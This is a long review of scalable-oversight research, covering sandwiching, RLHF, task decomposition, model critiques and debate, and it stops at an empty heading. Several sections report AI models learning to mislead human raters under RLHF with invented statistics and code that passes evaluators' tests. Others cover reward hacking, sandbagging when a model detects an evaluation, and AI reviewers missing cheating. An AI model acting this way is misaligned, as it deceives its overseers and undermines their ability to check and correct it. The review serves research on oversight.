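# Techniques for overseeing AI models that outperform their overseers: results since Ajeya Cotra's 2021 proposal

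## Cotra's 2021 proposal and its first test

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI models whose work the supervisors cannot reliably check. Developers shape a model's behavior largely by judging its output, so the result depends on the overseer, the person or weaker model that does the judging. For a long time researchers could study the problem only on paper or in toy settings, because the models that outperformed people did so at games and other tasks with exact rules. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that large language models had changed this. She proposed that researchers take models that already knew more than some people about a subject and work out how those people could supervise them well.

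### Training on human feedback

The usual way to train a model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters look at a model's answers and mark the ones they think are right, or pick the better of two. Paying people to judge every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' judgments. The original model then generates more answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the original model to produce more of the kinds of answers that score highly.

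Nothing in this loop checks whether an answer is correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the correctness of an answer, the approval of a human rater with limited time, and the score from the reward model. Developers train the model to raise the score and hope that approval and correctness rise with it. When raters cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good, the three may no longer rise together, and an assertive or flattering wrong answer can score as high as a right one. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting such errors without doing the task any better. It is usually easy to spot when the reward is crude, as in the well-known case of a program that was supposed to play a boat game but instead circled, hitting the same target repeatedly. Reward hacking that exploits a human rater's errors is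 harder to notice, because it fools the people who are supposed to catch it.

### The proposal

Cotra used health advice as an example. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and she thought it could probably give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would. But by default it continued whatever text it received as a random internet user might. Cotra called such a model "narrowly superhuman", meaning that it can outperform some reference group of people at a particular task, though not all people at all tasks. She asked how people who know less about illness than the model has learned could get its best advice, and how they could tell when they had.

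AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played better than any human and probably made moves that top players could not recognize as good. Cotra excluded it because Go is a verifiable task. A computer can work out who won, and with enough training, that signal alone brings out the program's full playing strength. She wanted fuzzy tasks, which have no adequate automatic score, such as giving advice, summarizing research or telling stories. The closest existing work was a 2020 project by Stiennon and colleagues, who used human feedback to train a model to summarize Reddit posts. The model's summaries beat the ones Reddit users had written, but the hired raters could still tell good summaries from bad ones, and Cotra was interested in cases where raters cannot.

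Cotra suggested developing oversight techniques through sandwiching. Researchers pick a model that is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then try to help the less capable group reach the more capable group's judgments. In her coding example, expert software engineers first provide demonstrations and feedback to train a model to write short functions. The researchers then start again and try to match that model's performance using only a process that people who cannot code could carry out.

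Cotra guessed that the non-coders would need some combination of four kinds of help:

- Models trained to improve people's judgments, for example by explaining technical terms or by finding and summarizing relevant papers. Recursive reward modeling, in which trained assistants help people evaluate the next and harder task, fits here, although Cotra did not name it.
- Breaking the problem down and splitting it among many people.
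- Models that explain what they are doing in simpler terms, connected to things the overseers already understand. Debate between models appears in her list only as a parenthesis to this item.
- Better training for the human workers, and ways to separate their good judgments from their mistakes.

The sharpest objection came from a reader commenting on the post, who expected any project that measured its success entirely by human feedback to be "completely and totally doomed", because it would select for output that looks good to people. Worse, he thought, its demonstrations would impress investors and engineers for the same reason. He exempted sandwiching on one condition, which he expected many to miss: the experts, and any data from them, must stay out of the training process. Cotra endorsed the condition and wrote that she should have stressed it more. The design's value depends on it.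 If the non-coders' model has learned to write code that merely looks right to non-coders, the engineers will catch it at the end, because the model can't have been trained to get past them.

The same reader gave an 80% probability that no solution to the problem would work across domains without major conceptual progress. The thread also compared the problem to a business owner who knows no law drafting a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. Even after centuries of practice, such a pair still tends to do worse than an owner who knows contract law.

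### People with a chatbot

Sandwiching has a natural scale. The bottom is what the overseers achieve unaided and the top is what experts achieve. A technique's performance gap recovered is the share of that distance it covers:

performance gap recovered = (aided − unaided) / (expert − unaided)

A value of 0 means the help made no difference, and a value of 1 means the overseers did as well as the experts.

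A reader who reviewed Cotra's post 20 months later found that hardly any sandwiching work had followed. The first direct test appeared in November 2022. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) described the proposal as still untested and tried a deliberately simple version. The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, gave people hard multiple-choice questions and let them chat freely with one of the company's assistants, a 52-billion-parameter model that was often wrong.

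Half of the participants answered questions from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other half answered questions from QuALITY, which asks about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. Any fluent reader could answer those questions given half an hour, so the experimenters made the participants weak overseers by limiting them to five minutes. The assistant had the whole story in its input. The table below shows accuracy in percent, and its last column applies the formula to the figures of Bowman and colleagues.

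| Task | People alone | Model alone | Model, best prompting | People with model | Expert estimate | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2 | 57.2 | 65.6 | 75.4 | 90.0 | 55% |
| QuALITY, five minutes | 48.6 | 59.2 | 66.9 | 76.8 | 93.5 | 63% |

The gain was 18.2 of a possible 32.8 points on MMLU and 28.2 of a possible 44.9 on QuALITY. People and the model together beat either one alone by a wide margin, using only conversation.

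The experiment was small and easier than the real problem in several ways. Each task had five participants, and the researchers dropped the best performer from each group because that person, working alone, outscored the model (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY), and sandwiching requires a model that outperforms its unaided overseers. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which is feedback real overseers never get. The participants do not seem to have learned much from it, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. The researchers did not train the model on the participants' judgments. The expert figures are published estimates, and the one for MMLU is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score.

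The choice of baseline is also a problem. Someone who copied the best-prompted model's answers without reading them would have scored 65.6% on MMLU and 66.9% on QuALITY. By the formula, that person would have recovered 26% and 41% of the gap without doing any oversight.

### Oversight or deference

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) analyzed participants' behavior in transcripts from Bowman's team. On MMLU, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. Participants did best when they sent none. Each additional message was associated with a 7% drop in the odds of a correct answer, and the pattern appeared again in a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that much simpler behavior than cross-examination may explain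 some of the gain, with participants giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's.

The correlation is not conclusive, since people naturally ask more about questions they find hard. But a rough calculation shows how much the strategy could raise scores. If people either know an answer or guess among the four options, a score of 57.2% alone means they know about 43% of the answers. If they defer on the other 57% to a model that is right 57.2% of the time, they score 75.6%, close to the observed 75.4%. This assumes that the model does equally well on the questions people know and on those they don't, which is generous to the strategy. Still, people could reach a score of about that size without any skill at spotting the model's errors.

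Such a gain also shrinks as models improve. By the same calculation, the human would add about two percentage points to the accuracy of a model that is right 95% of the time. The human would still miss every mistake the model makes on questions the human cannot answer, and those are the mistakes oversight is meant to catch.

On QuALITY, by contrast, Recchia's team found no link between the amount of conversation and accuracy, and they point out that people who had no time to read the story could seldom have known the answer on their own. Bowman's participants said they asked the assistant for a quotation that contained the answer, then searched the passage for it. This was a real check, and it worked because the overseer could search the text for the evidence even without time to read it.

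Recchia's team then ran two experiments of their own with questions that lay people could hardly answer unaided. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 before answering. They were right 69% of the time, less often than the model alone, which was right 75% of the time. Showing them a short model-written argument for each option raised their accuracy to 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's.

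The main experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, knew that such answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help them check the answer. The group with suggestions got 73% right, the group without them got 74%, and GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

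Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Many treated a failure to find a contradiction as confirmation. GPT-4's suggestions were also mediocre. On the questions it had got wrong, domain experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions would have steered a novice toward the truth. The result is therefore evidence against these particular aids, used by these novices on very hard questions, and Recchia's team claim no more than that. They add that they knew of no public test in which an oversight method had helped human judges more than simply showing them a frontier model's own answer.

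### When training rewards approval

The model stayed fixed in all of these experiments. The commenter worried about what happens once developers train a model on its overseers' approval, and Wen and colleagues measured this. They used RLHF to train small language models on QuALITY and on APPS, a set of programming problems, and had people judge the output before and after training. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, which they could run on their own test cases.

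After training, approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 points in two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 points in programming, but correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in the reading task with one reward model, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. The trained models backed wrong answers with invented statistics and consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote.

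These results need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that in the reading task the reward model never saw the story, while the model in training saw a version cut so short that about 86–88% of the questions had become unanswerable. Under those conditions, the model could not learn to answer correctly and could learn little except to be persuasive. Chandna and colleagues fixed one of the two reading set-ups, using a newer model that could fit the full story. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain on the programming task, where a milder form of the same truncation affected about a third of the problems.

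Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They stand by their claim, arguing that truncation is common in practice and that a reward model without the story imitates a rater who has no time to read it. The second point has some force, since fuzzy tasks are by definition those where the reward cannot measure the truth directly. But it does not justify withholding the story from the model itself, which the paper did not disclose. The models did mislead the evaluators, and by large margins, but the experiment cannot show how often ordinary training produces models that mislead people this way.

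Chandna's team do not dispute the general risk, and *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reports something like it in current systems. It reports no obviously intentional lies from Anthropic's models, but says their output on very hard tasks is quite often extremely misleading. It also says AI reviewers are much more likely to miss cheating when nobody has told them to look for it. These claims rest on one researcher's experience, not a controlled measurement.

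### Beyond the best humans

Every experiment so far had an answer key. Cotra knew that eventually there would be none, and in an appendix she considered a model that picks stocks better than any human analyst. She started by assuming that techniques which let less capable people match more capable ones "stand a good chance of just continuing to work" past that point. Her conditions were that the experts' knowledge had not leaked into the tools, and that the same tools had worked in several domains and for people at several levels of ability. If these were met, she saw no particular reason for the tools to fail just as models go from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better.

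Nobody has tested this assumption, and sandwiching experiments cannot test it because they need people who outperform the model. For example, overseers could answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest. This method can score well in a sandwiching experiment but is almost useless when the model outperforms everyone. Cotra's conditions might rule it out, since trying it with people of different abilities would show that the gain depends on what they already knew.

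She also proposed checks for models beyond that point. Researchers could give the same assistance to professional analysts and to ordinary people, train one stock-picking model on each group's feedback, and see whether the two models behave alike. They should if the method works, because the overseers' own expertise would no longer matter. Researchers could also compare either model with one trained on what the stocks did over the following year. The second check is stricter, because a sufficiently persuasive model could lead both groups to the same wrong answer.

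## Splitting tasks up and giving overseers AI critiques

Bowman's participants could check a chatbot's answers about a story by searching the text for a quotation. No single quotation can show whether a summary of a whole novel is good, and reading the novel to find out takes more than a day's work. Task decomposition, which OpenAI tried on books in 2021, splits such a job into parts small enough for an overseer to judge, then combines the results.

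### Summarizing books in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize books, mostly fiction, that averaged more than 100,000 words. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of one), so it worked in stages:

1. A fixed program cut the book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens each.
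2. The model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens. For context, it also received its own summaries of earlier passages.
3. The program joined 10 to 13 of these summaries end to end, and the model summarized the result, which left about 20 second-level summaries for the whole book.
4. The model summarized groups of those, and so on until a single summary remained, usually at the fourth level.

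Human raters wrote example summaries and then picked the better of two model-written ones, and the team trained the model on these choices with RLHF. At every level, the raters judged a summary only against the text the model had just summarized. That text was a passage of the book at the first level and a series of model-written summaries at higher levels, where raters worked without reading the book. By contrast, reading a whole book took a rater more than 12 hours and summarizing it took another hour, over 50 times as long as one piece of the divided task.

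For the final test, the team used 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but on average they were clearly better than the model's, which often read like lists of events.

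Whole-book summaries also scored well below the summaries at any single level, because errors built up from one level to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A rater one level up would have seen only that summary, and so would have counted a second-level summary that repeated the proposal as accurate.

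Wu and colleagues considered letting raters consult the book whenever the lower summaries looked confused or contradictory. They thought this might have reduced the build-up of errors, but they kept the simpler design because their models could read so little at once and because it would have made the raters' job harder. Consulting the book would not have solved every problem, since a detail in a mystery may matter only because of something that happens 200 pages later, and resentment may grow slowly through moments that are each too small for a chapter summary.

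Training on the upper levels also helped little. A model trained only on the first passages of each book and one second-level summary of them did about as well on whole books as a model trained on every level. Further training on every level made the largest model noticeably worse, and the team could not say why. One possible cause was the quality of the input, since raters agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. However, more training on the first level generally led to better-rated summaries on the second.

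### Repairing programs in pieces

The book project had no comparison group of raters working without decomposition. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, ran that comparison on code. They recruited 11 expert programmers, including six olympiad medalists, and 19 programmers who could hardly solve hard problems. The programmers spent a total of 177 hours repairing faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for 30 competition problems. In the decomposed version, a model had first rewritten the program as smaller functions, each with a description of its subtask. The rewritten program had to give the same outputs as the original on the test cases, so that the model could not repair the program itself.

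A bad split can make a program harder to debug. The team therefore scored each one by its "assistive value":

assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ q(t) dt

Here q(t) is the share of tests the program passes after a person has worked on it for time t, and T is the length of the session. The value is the area under the curve, so a split scores higher if people fix more of the program and fix it sooner. The researchers collected repair sessions with different splits and put some of them into prompts as examples. One prompted model then criticized a proposed split, another revised it and a third picked the best candidate. People were no better than chance at guessing which of two splits would help more, with an accuracy of 49.5%. GPT-3.5 reached 62.5% after seeing the examples, and GPT-4 did better.

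Decomposition raised the share of programs that non-experts fully repaired from 30.0% to 63.3%, and the experts' share from 56.7% to 90%. With decomposition, non-experts took 12 minutes instead of 40 to pass an average of 68% of tests. Nearly all the benefit came on hard problems, with little difference on those that non-experts could repair in under 25 minutes without help.

By the formula for performance gap recovered, the non-experts closed more than the whole gap to unaided experts and a little over half the gap to experts who had the same help. Both figures come from an easier job than most oversight. Participants were debugging programs that all contained faults, whereas an overseer usually has to work out whether anything is wrong. Code with tests is also a verifiable task. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026), a research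 note from November, covers the harder-to-verify task of checking research. It found that decomposition beat a lone judge, though by a margin within noise, and that debate barely beat one.

### Recursive reward modeling

In the book project, summaries from one level helped people judge summaries at the next. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) had proposed a general version of this three years earlier. Developers first use human feedback to train an assistant on a task people can judge unaided. People then use that assistant to judge work on a harder task, and their judgments train a second model. The second model helps them judge work on a third task, and so on. The proposal assumes that judging a piece of work is usually easier than producing it, and that helping to judge it is a simpler and narrower job than the work itself.

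One of their examples is a model that writes fantasy novels. In the first round, developers train an assistant to summarize plots and describe how the characters develop. Raters can judge its summaries by comparing them with some chapters. In the second round, the developers train the novel-writing model. It writes two drafts, and the raters read the assistant's notes on each, check the chapters where the assistant noted a problem, and choose the better draft. The developers then use these choices to train the model with RLHF.

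Suppose the assistant tends to leave contradictions out of its summaries. For example, a character dies in chapter 3 and returns in chapter 20, and the summary omits the death. The first-round raters compared too few chapters to notice. In the second round, drafts with broken plots then look as good as sound ones, so training doesn't discourage them, and it favors them if they happen to be more exciting. If the novelist later helps people judge something harder, such as a plan for a ten-book series, the blind spot carries over. By then the raters are further from the original text and less likely to spot it.

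Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would accumulate like this or whether developers could limit them, for instance by using several assistants or training some to look for the others' mistakes. They argue that if the errors stay bounded, one could show that the whole chain is aligned with an argument like mathematical induction, in which the first assistant is aligned and each round preserves alignment. But if each round kept only 95% of the previous round's reliability and nothing repaired the loss, about 60% would be left after ten rounds.

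The book project comes closest to a test of several rounds, and Wu's team describe it as a form of recursive reward modeling. Errors accumulated, but every level was the same kind of task, and the raters could not check the summaries against the text being summarized. A design that allowed this might work better.

### Critiques as the first round

An obvious first way to help overseers is to give them critiques, which are model-written accounts of what is wrong with an answer. People can often confirm a flaw much faster than they can find it.

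OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). The team trained a model on human-written critiques of short summaries, where each summary covered one aspect of a passage. Raters then listed the flaws in new summaries, either alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques. They found about 50% more flaws with the critiques.

Some of those could have been false alarms that the raters accepted too readily. To check, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a subtle flaw that the writer recorded. Raters found the planted flaws 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The summaries' writers judged 71% of the assisted raters' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted raters', so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest. With help, raters also found fault with 78% of the summaries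 written by the model itself, up from 54%, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Most of the additional flaws were minor, and the task took people ten minutes at most, so it was not beyond the overseers' abilities. Even with help, they missed more than half of the planted flaws.

A model's critiques help overseers only with the flaws they mention. Saunders's team had trained the same model to say whether an answer contained any flaws, and wanted to know whether its critiques revealed flaws as well as it could detect them. They sampled two answers to the same question and picked the better one in two ways. The first method chose the answer that the model scored as less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model criticized each answer, people judged how valid and severe the criticisms were, and the team chose the answer with the less severe problem.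 If the critiques conveyed everything behind the score, both methods should have picked equally good answers.

The score picked better summaries than the critiques did, and this gap stayed about the same as models grew. The score also did better on logic puzzles, but the critiques did better on addition and reading questions. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not express as critiques. Some of the gap may be harmless, since a model could learn that a certain writing style goes with weaker answers without being able to name a flaw in any of them. But the rest would be a serious problem for the approach, because an overseer who relies on critiques would not learn about flaws that the model detects but leaves out.

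### Bugs found and bugs invented

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved to real programming requests from OpenAI's training data. They trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, with RLHF, which required people to rate critiques. Raters need to know what is wrong with the code to do this well, so the team had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors wrote down each bug and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three tries. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, already knowing what a good one should mention.

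The human reviewers in the comparison group had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Both CriticGPT and ChatGPT without the special training caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. On code containing errors ChatGPT had made naturally, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, human reviewers agreed in 24% of cases that it was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is somewhat biased in CriticGPT's favor, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

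CriticGPT and ChatGPT both invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT, but the researchers still call its rate quite high. Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also contain more false ones. The team could shift this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest total of reward-model score plus a bonus for each passage flagged. They did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

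Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. They mostly deleted CriticGPT's bad comments and less often added new ones. Removing bad comments helps, because a false alarm can lead a rater to mark down good code, but the contractors did little to catch what CriticGPT had missed.

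Neither OpenAI team trained a model on the assisted judgments, which would have been the second round of the loop. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but acknowledged that a critic with consistent biases could make the model worse. They did not know whether critiques could support further rounds.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, trained on critiques with no people involved. A weaker model criticized a stronger one's answers, and the stronger one revised them. First-try accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on an instruction-following test, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on hard science questions. Much of the instruction-following gain may come from simply having a second go, since the score was still 68.3% when the researchers used critiques selected, where possible, for having turned a right answer into a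 wrong one. For training, their method kept only critiques that led to a correct revision, so it needs an answer key as they ran it.

### Relying too much on the help

A rater must be willing to disagree with the model to delete a false comment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the danger of over-reliance. A rater who gets the answer along with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the assistant, which would leave little point in having the rater. Recchia's team had suspected something similar in Bowman's transcripts.

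In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, looked at which kinds of help cause it. Their raters were online workers who checked whether single sentences from the company's Gemini models were true. A fact-checking model with web search got 87.7% of 1,918 sentences right, against 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among them. The researchers ran the model 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by how much the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, raters got 71.3% right and the model got 60.5%. Giving raters those sentences and leaving the rest to the model brought overall accuracy to 89.3%.

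The team then tried ten forms of assistance on the share of the task given to human raters. When raters saw the model's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the model too much. When they saw only search results and quoted evidence, they became more accurate where the model was right and no less accurate where it was wrong. With this form of assistance, the combined system reached 91.3%.

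As the raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them toward a verdict made them less accurate. An assistant that helps new raters may therefore need changing a few weeks later, and a single session would not reveal this.

Dividing the work by confidence also means that no person checks the sentences the model is confident about. Going by the team's figures, those sentences contained roughly 125 of the model's about 236 mistakes. Missing them may be acceptable for ordinary fact-checking, but it is more worrying for oversight.

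Some current work tries to give overseers evidence they can check for themselves. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the research organization Transluce for an assistant that answers questions about another model's behavior. If someone asked when a model sandbags (deliberately performs below its ability), the assistant would turn the question into a short program. The program might give the model the same tasks with and without a label announcing a safety evaluation, have a third model grade the replies, and report whether quality dropped by more than a set amount. The assistant would look for the kinds of task where quality drops this much, and a person could run the code to confirm the result.

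Transluce plans to train the assistant on a very large number of such programs and their results, in stages that show whether the approach is working. Steinhardt argues that this training data can never be "wrong", because running a program always gives its true output. That is correct, but a program can run perfectly and still measure the wrong thing, so somebody still has to judge whether it answers the question. In the sandbagging example, the result depends on the third model's grades and on whether the label really makes the model behave as if someone were testing it.

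## Debate before a weaker judge

A rater who does not understand the code cannot tell real bugs from ones CriticGPT invented. In a debate, a second model answers the criticism, the first replies, and they continue until their disagreement is reduced to something the rater can check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train models. Most researchers have so far tested the simpler question of whether a judge picks the right answer more often after reading a debate between existing models.

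### The game

1. Two debaters receive a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
4. That debater wins and the other loses, so neither gains by helping its opponent.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are arguing over where a judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Each debater attacks the weakest point in what the other has just said, so the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. A short debate can therefore settle a question that would take a very long time to discuss in full.

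The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and his co-authors illustrate it by counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice claims there are 169. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test a thousand. Alice must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. Her two counts have to add up to 169, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about ten rounds, she is defending a false claim about a single number, which the judge tests. Lying is harder here because Alice has to defend a false count in every round, while Bob only has to know which half contains an error.

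Complexity theory gives a more general version. Let *q* be the question and *H* the judge's checking procedure. With one model, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some answer *x* passes the check. With an opponent, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some answer passes the check whatever objection *y* the opponent raises. Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. If the judge's checking time and the number of turns grow only polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Checking one model's answer covers only NP, which most computer scientists believe is a smaller class.

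The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never gets the final check wrong. Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe what they want to hear, especially when both debaters accept a premise that the judge rejects. Many real arguments also combine several weak pieces of evidence, so no single point decides them. A dishonest debater may also be able to make an argument so complicated that an honest opponent cannot find the flaw.

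"AI Safety via Debate" tested the game on pictures of handwritten digits because language models could not yet debate in 2018. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels. Two search programs, one honest and one lying, each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% with the debaters' pixels, though its accuracy with the debaters fell to 74.4% if the liar did not have to name a digit in advance. The debaters could see the whole picture, and the paper used this extra knowledge as a stand-in for better thinking. Many later experiments also gave debaters extra information in place of greater ability.

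### Consultancy

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison to test whether having an opponent matters. A single expert argues for an answer while the judge asks questions. The experimenters choose the answer at random, so the consultant argues for a wrong one half the time. They intended this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model is equally ready to defend true and false answers and the rater cannot tell them apart.

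*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. But a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, unlike an ordinary assistant. A judge who believed every consultant would therefore score 50%, which makes consultancy easy for debate to beat. Open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it thinks is right, is closer to real use. A developer would also want to know whether debate beats letting the judge answer alone.

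### When the judge cannot see the text

The first experiments with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions from QuALITY, the short-story test that Bowman's team also used. Crowd workers then had 90 seconds to choose an answer, with the story, the arguments and supporting quotations in front of them. They did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments.

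The debates may have been too short, since neither writer had replied to the other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments and gave more carefully selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw both rounds of argument were right 72.2% of the time, not significantly different from the 74.8% for judges who saw only the story and quotations.

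Michael's team did not let judges read the story. The debaters, most of them students on New York University's debate team, could read it and show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 was unconvincing as a consultant for wrong answers, and judges were right more often when it argued for a wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

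In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got debate to work with models arguing both sides. Their strongest debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive one. The table shows judges' accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Alone, no text | Consultancy | Debate | With the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
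| People | 60 | 78 | 88 | at least 89 (estimate) |
| Models | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |

Measured by performance gap recovered, debate closed a little over 60% of the model judges' gap and consultancy about 13%. Making the arguments more persuasive raised accuracy in debate, where it helped the honest side more, and lowered it in consultancy, where it helped dishonest consultants more. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference.

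### Why a hidden text favors debate

These set-ups have an information asymmetry: the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. The judge lacks information rather than skill, so a debater can help by quoting the decisive sentence. A dishonest consultant can omit that sentence, but in a debate the dishonest side's opponent will quote it. Michael and colleagues examined consultancies in which the judge chose the wrong answer, and in 52% of them the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Parrish's judges already had the quotations and some time with the story, so the arguments could add less.

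The software that confirms quotations matters just as much. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is true, and the judge could not tell. Irving's team had similarly argued that debating the result of a coin flip is useless if the coin stays covered.

A model that is better than its overseers at biology or mathematics knows more than the contents of one document they haven't read. A debater may have no sentence to quote that shows whether an inference is valid, and the judge may miss the mistake even with all the relevant facts.

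### When the judge sees everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on nine sets of questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Three sets came with a text that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which covered mathematics, science, logic and questions about images, among other topics, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the much weaker Gemma 7B to another copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

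Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, its results were mixed. When a text was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, though judges who could read the text did better. On text questions where nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 gained slightly from debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro did not gain significantly, while Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate than alone. Kenton's team think that Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to learn from copies of itself. They also suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions rather than to judge arguments.

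In a further experiment, the model chose which answer to argue for. In open consultancy, the consultant often convinced judges whether its answer was right or wrong. In open debate, where an opponent argued for the other answer, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices but also more of the right ones. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy.

That is partly because the model chose correctly on 88% of those questions, so a judge who always agreed with it would score 88%. At that rate, debate has to gain more than seven points of accuracy on the model's wrong answers to make up for each point it loses on the right ones. An overseer might still accept that loss to catch more of the model's mistakes.

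The results also depend on how much stronger the debaters are than the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models oversight as a contest between players with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games in eleven. At a 400-point gap, the paper estimates that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in three other oversight games. All four rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

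### What a critic has to offer

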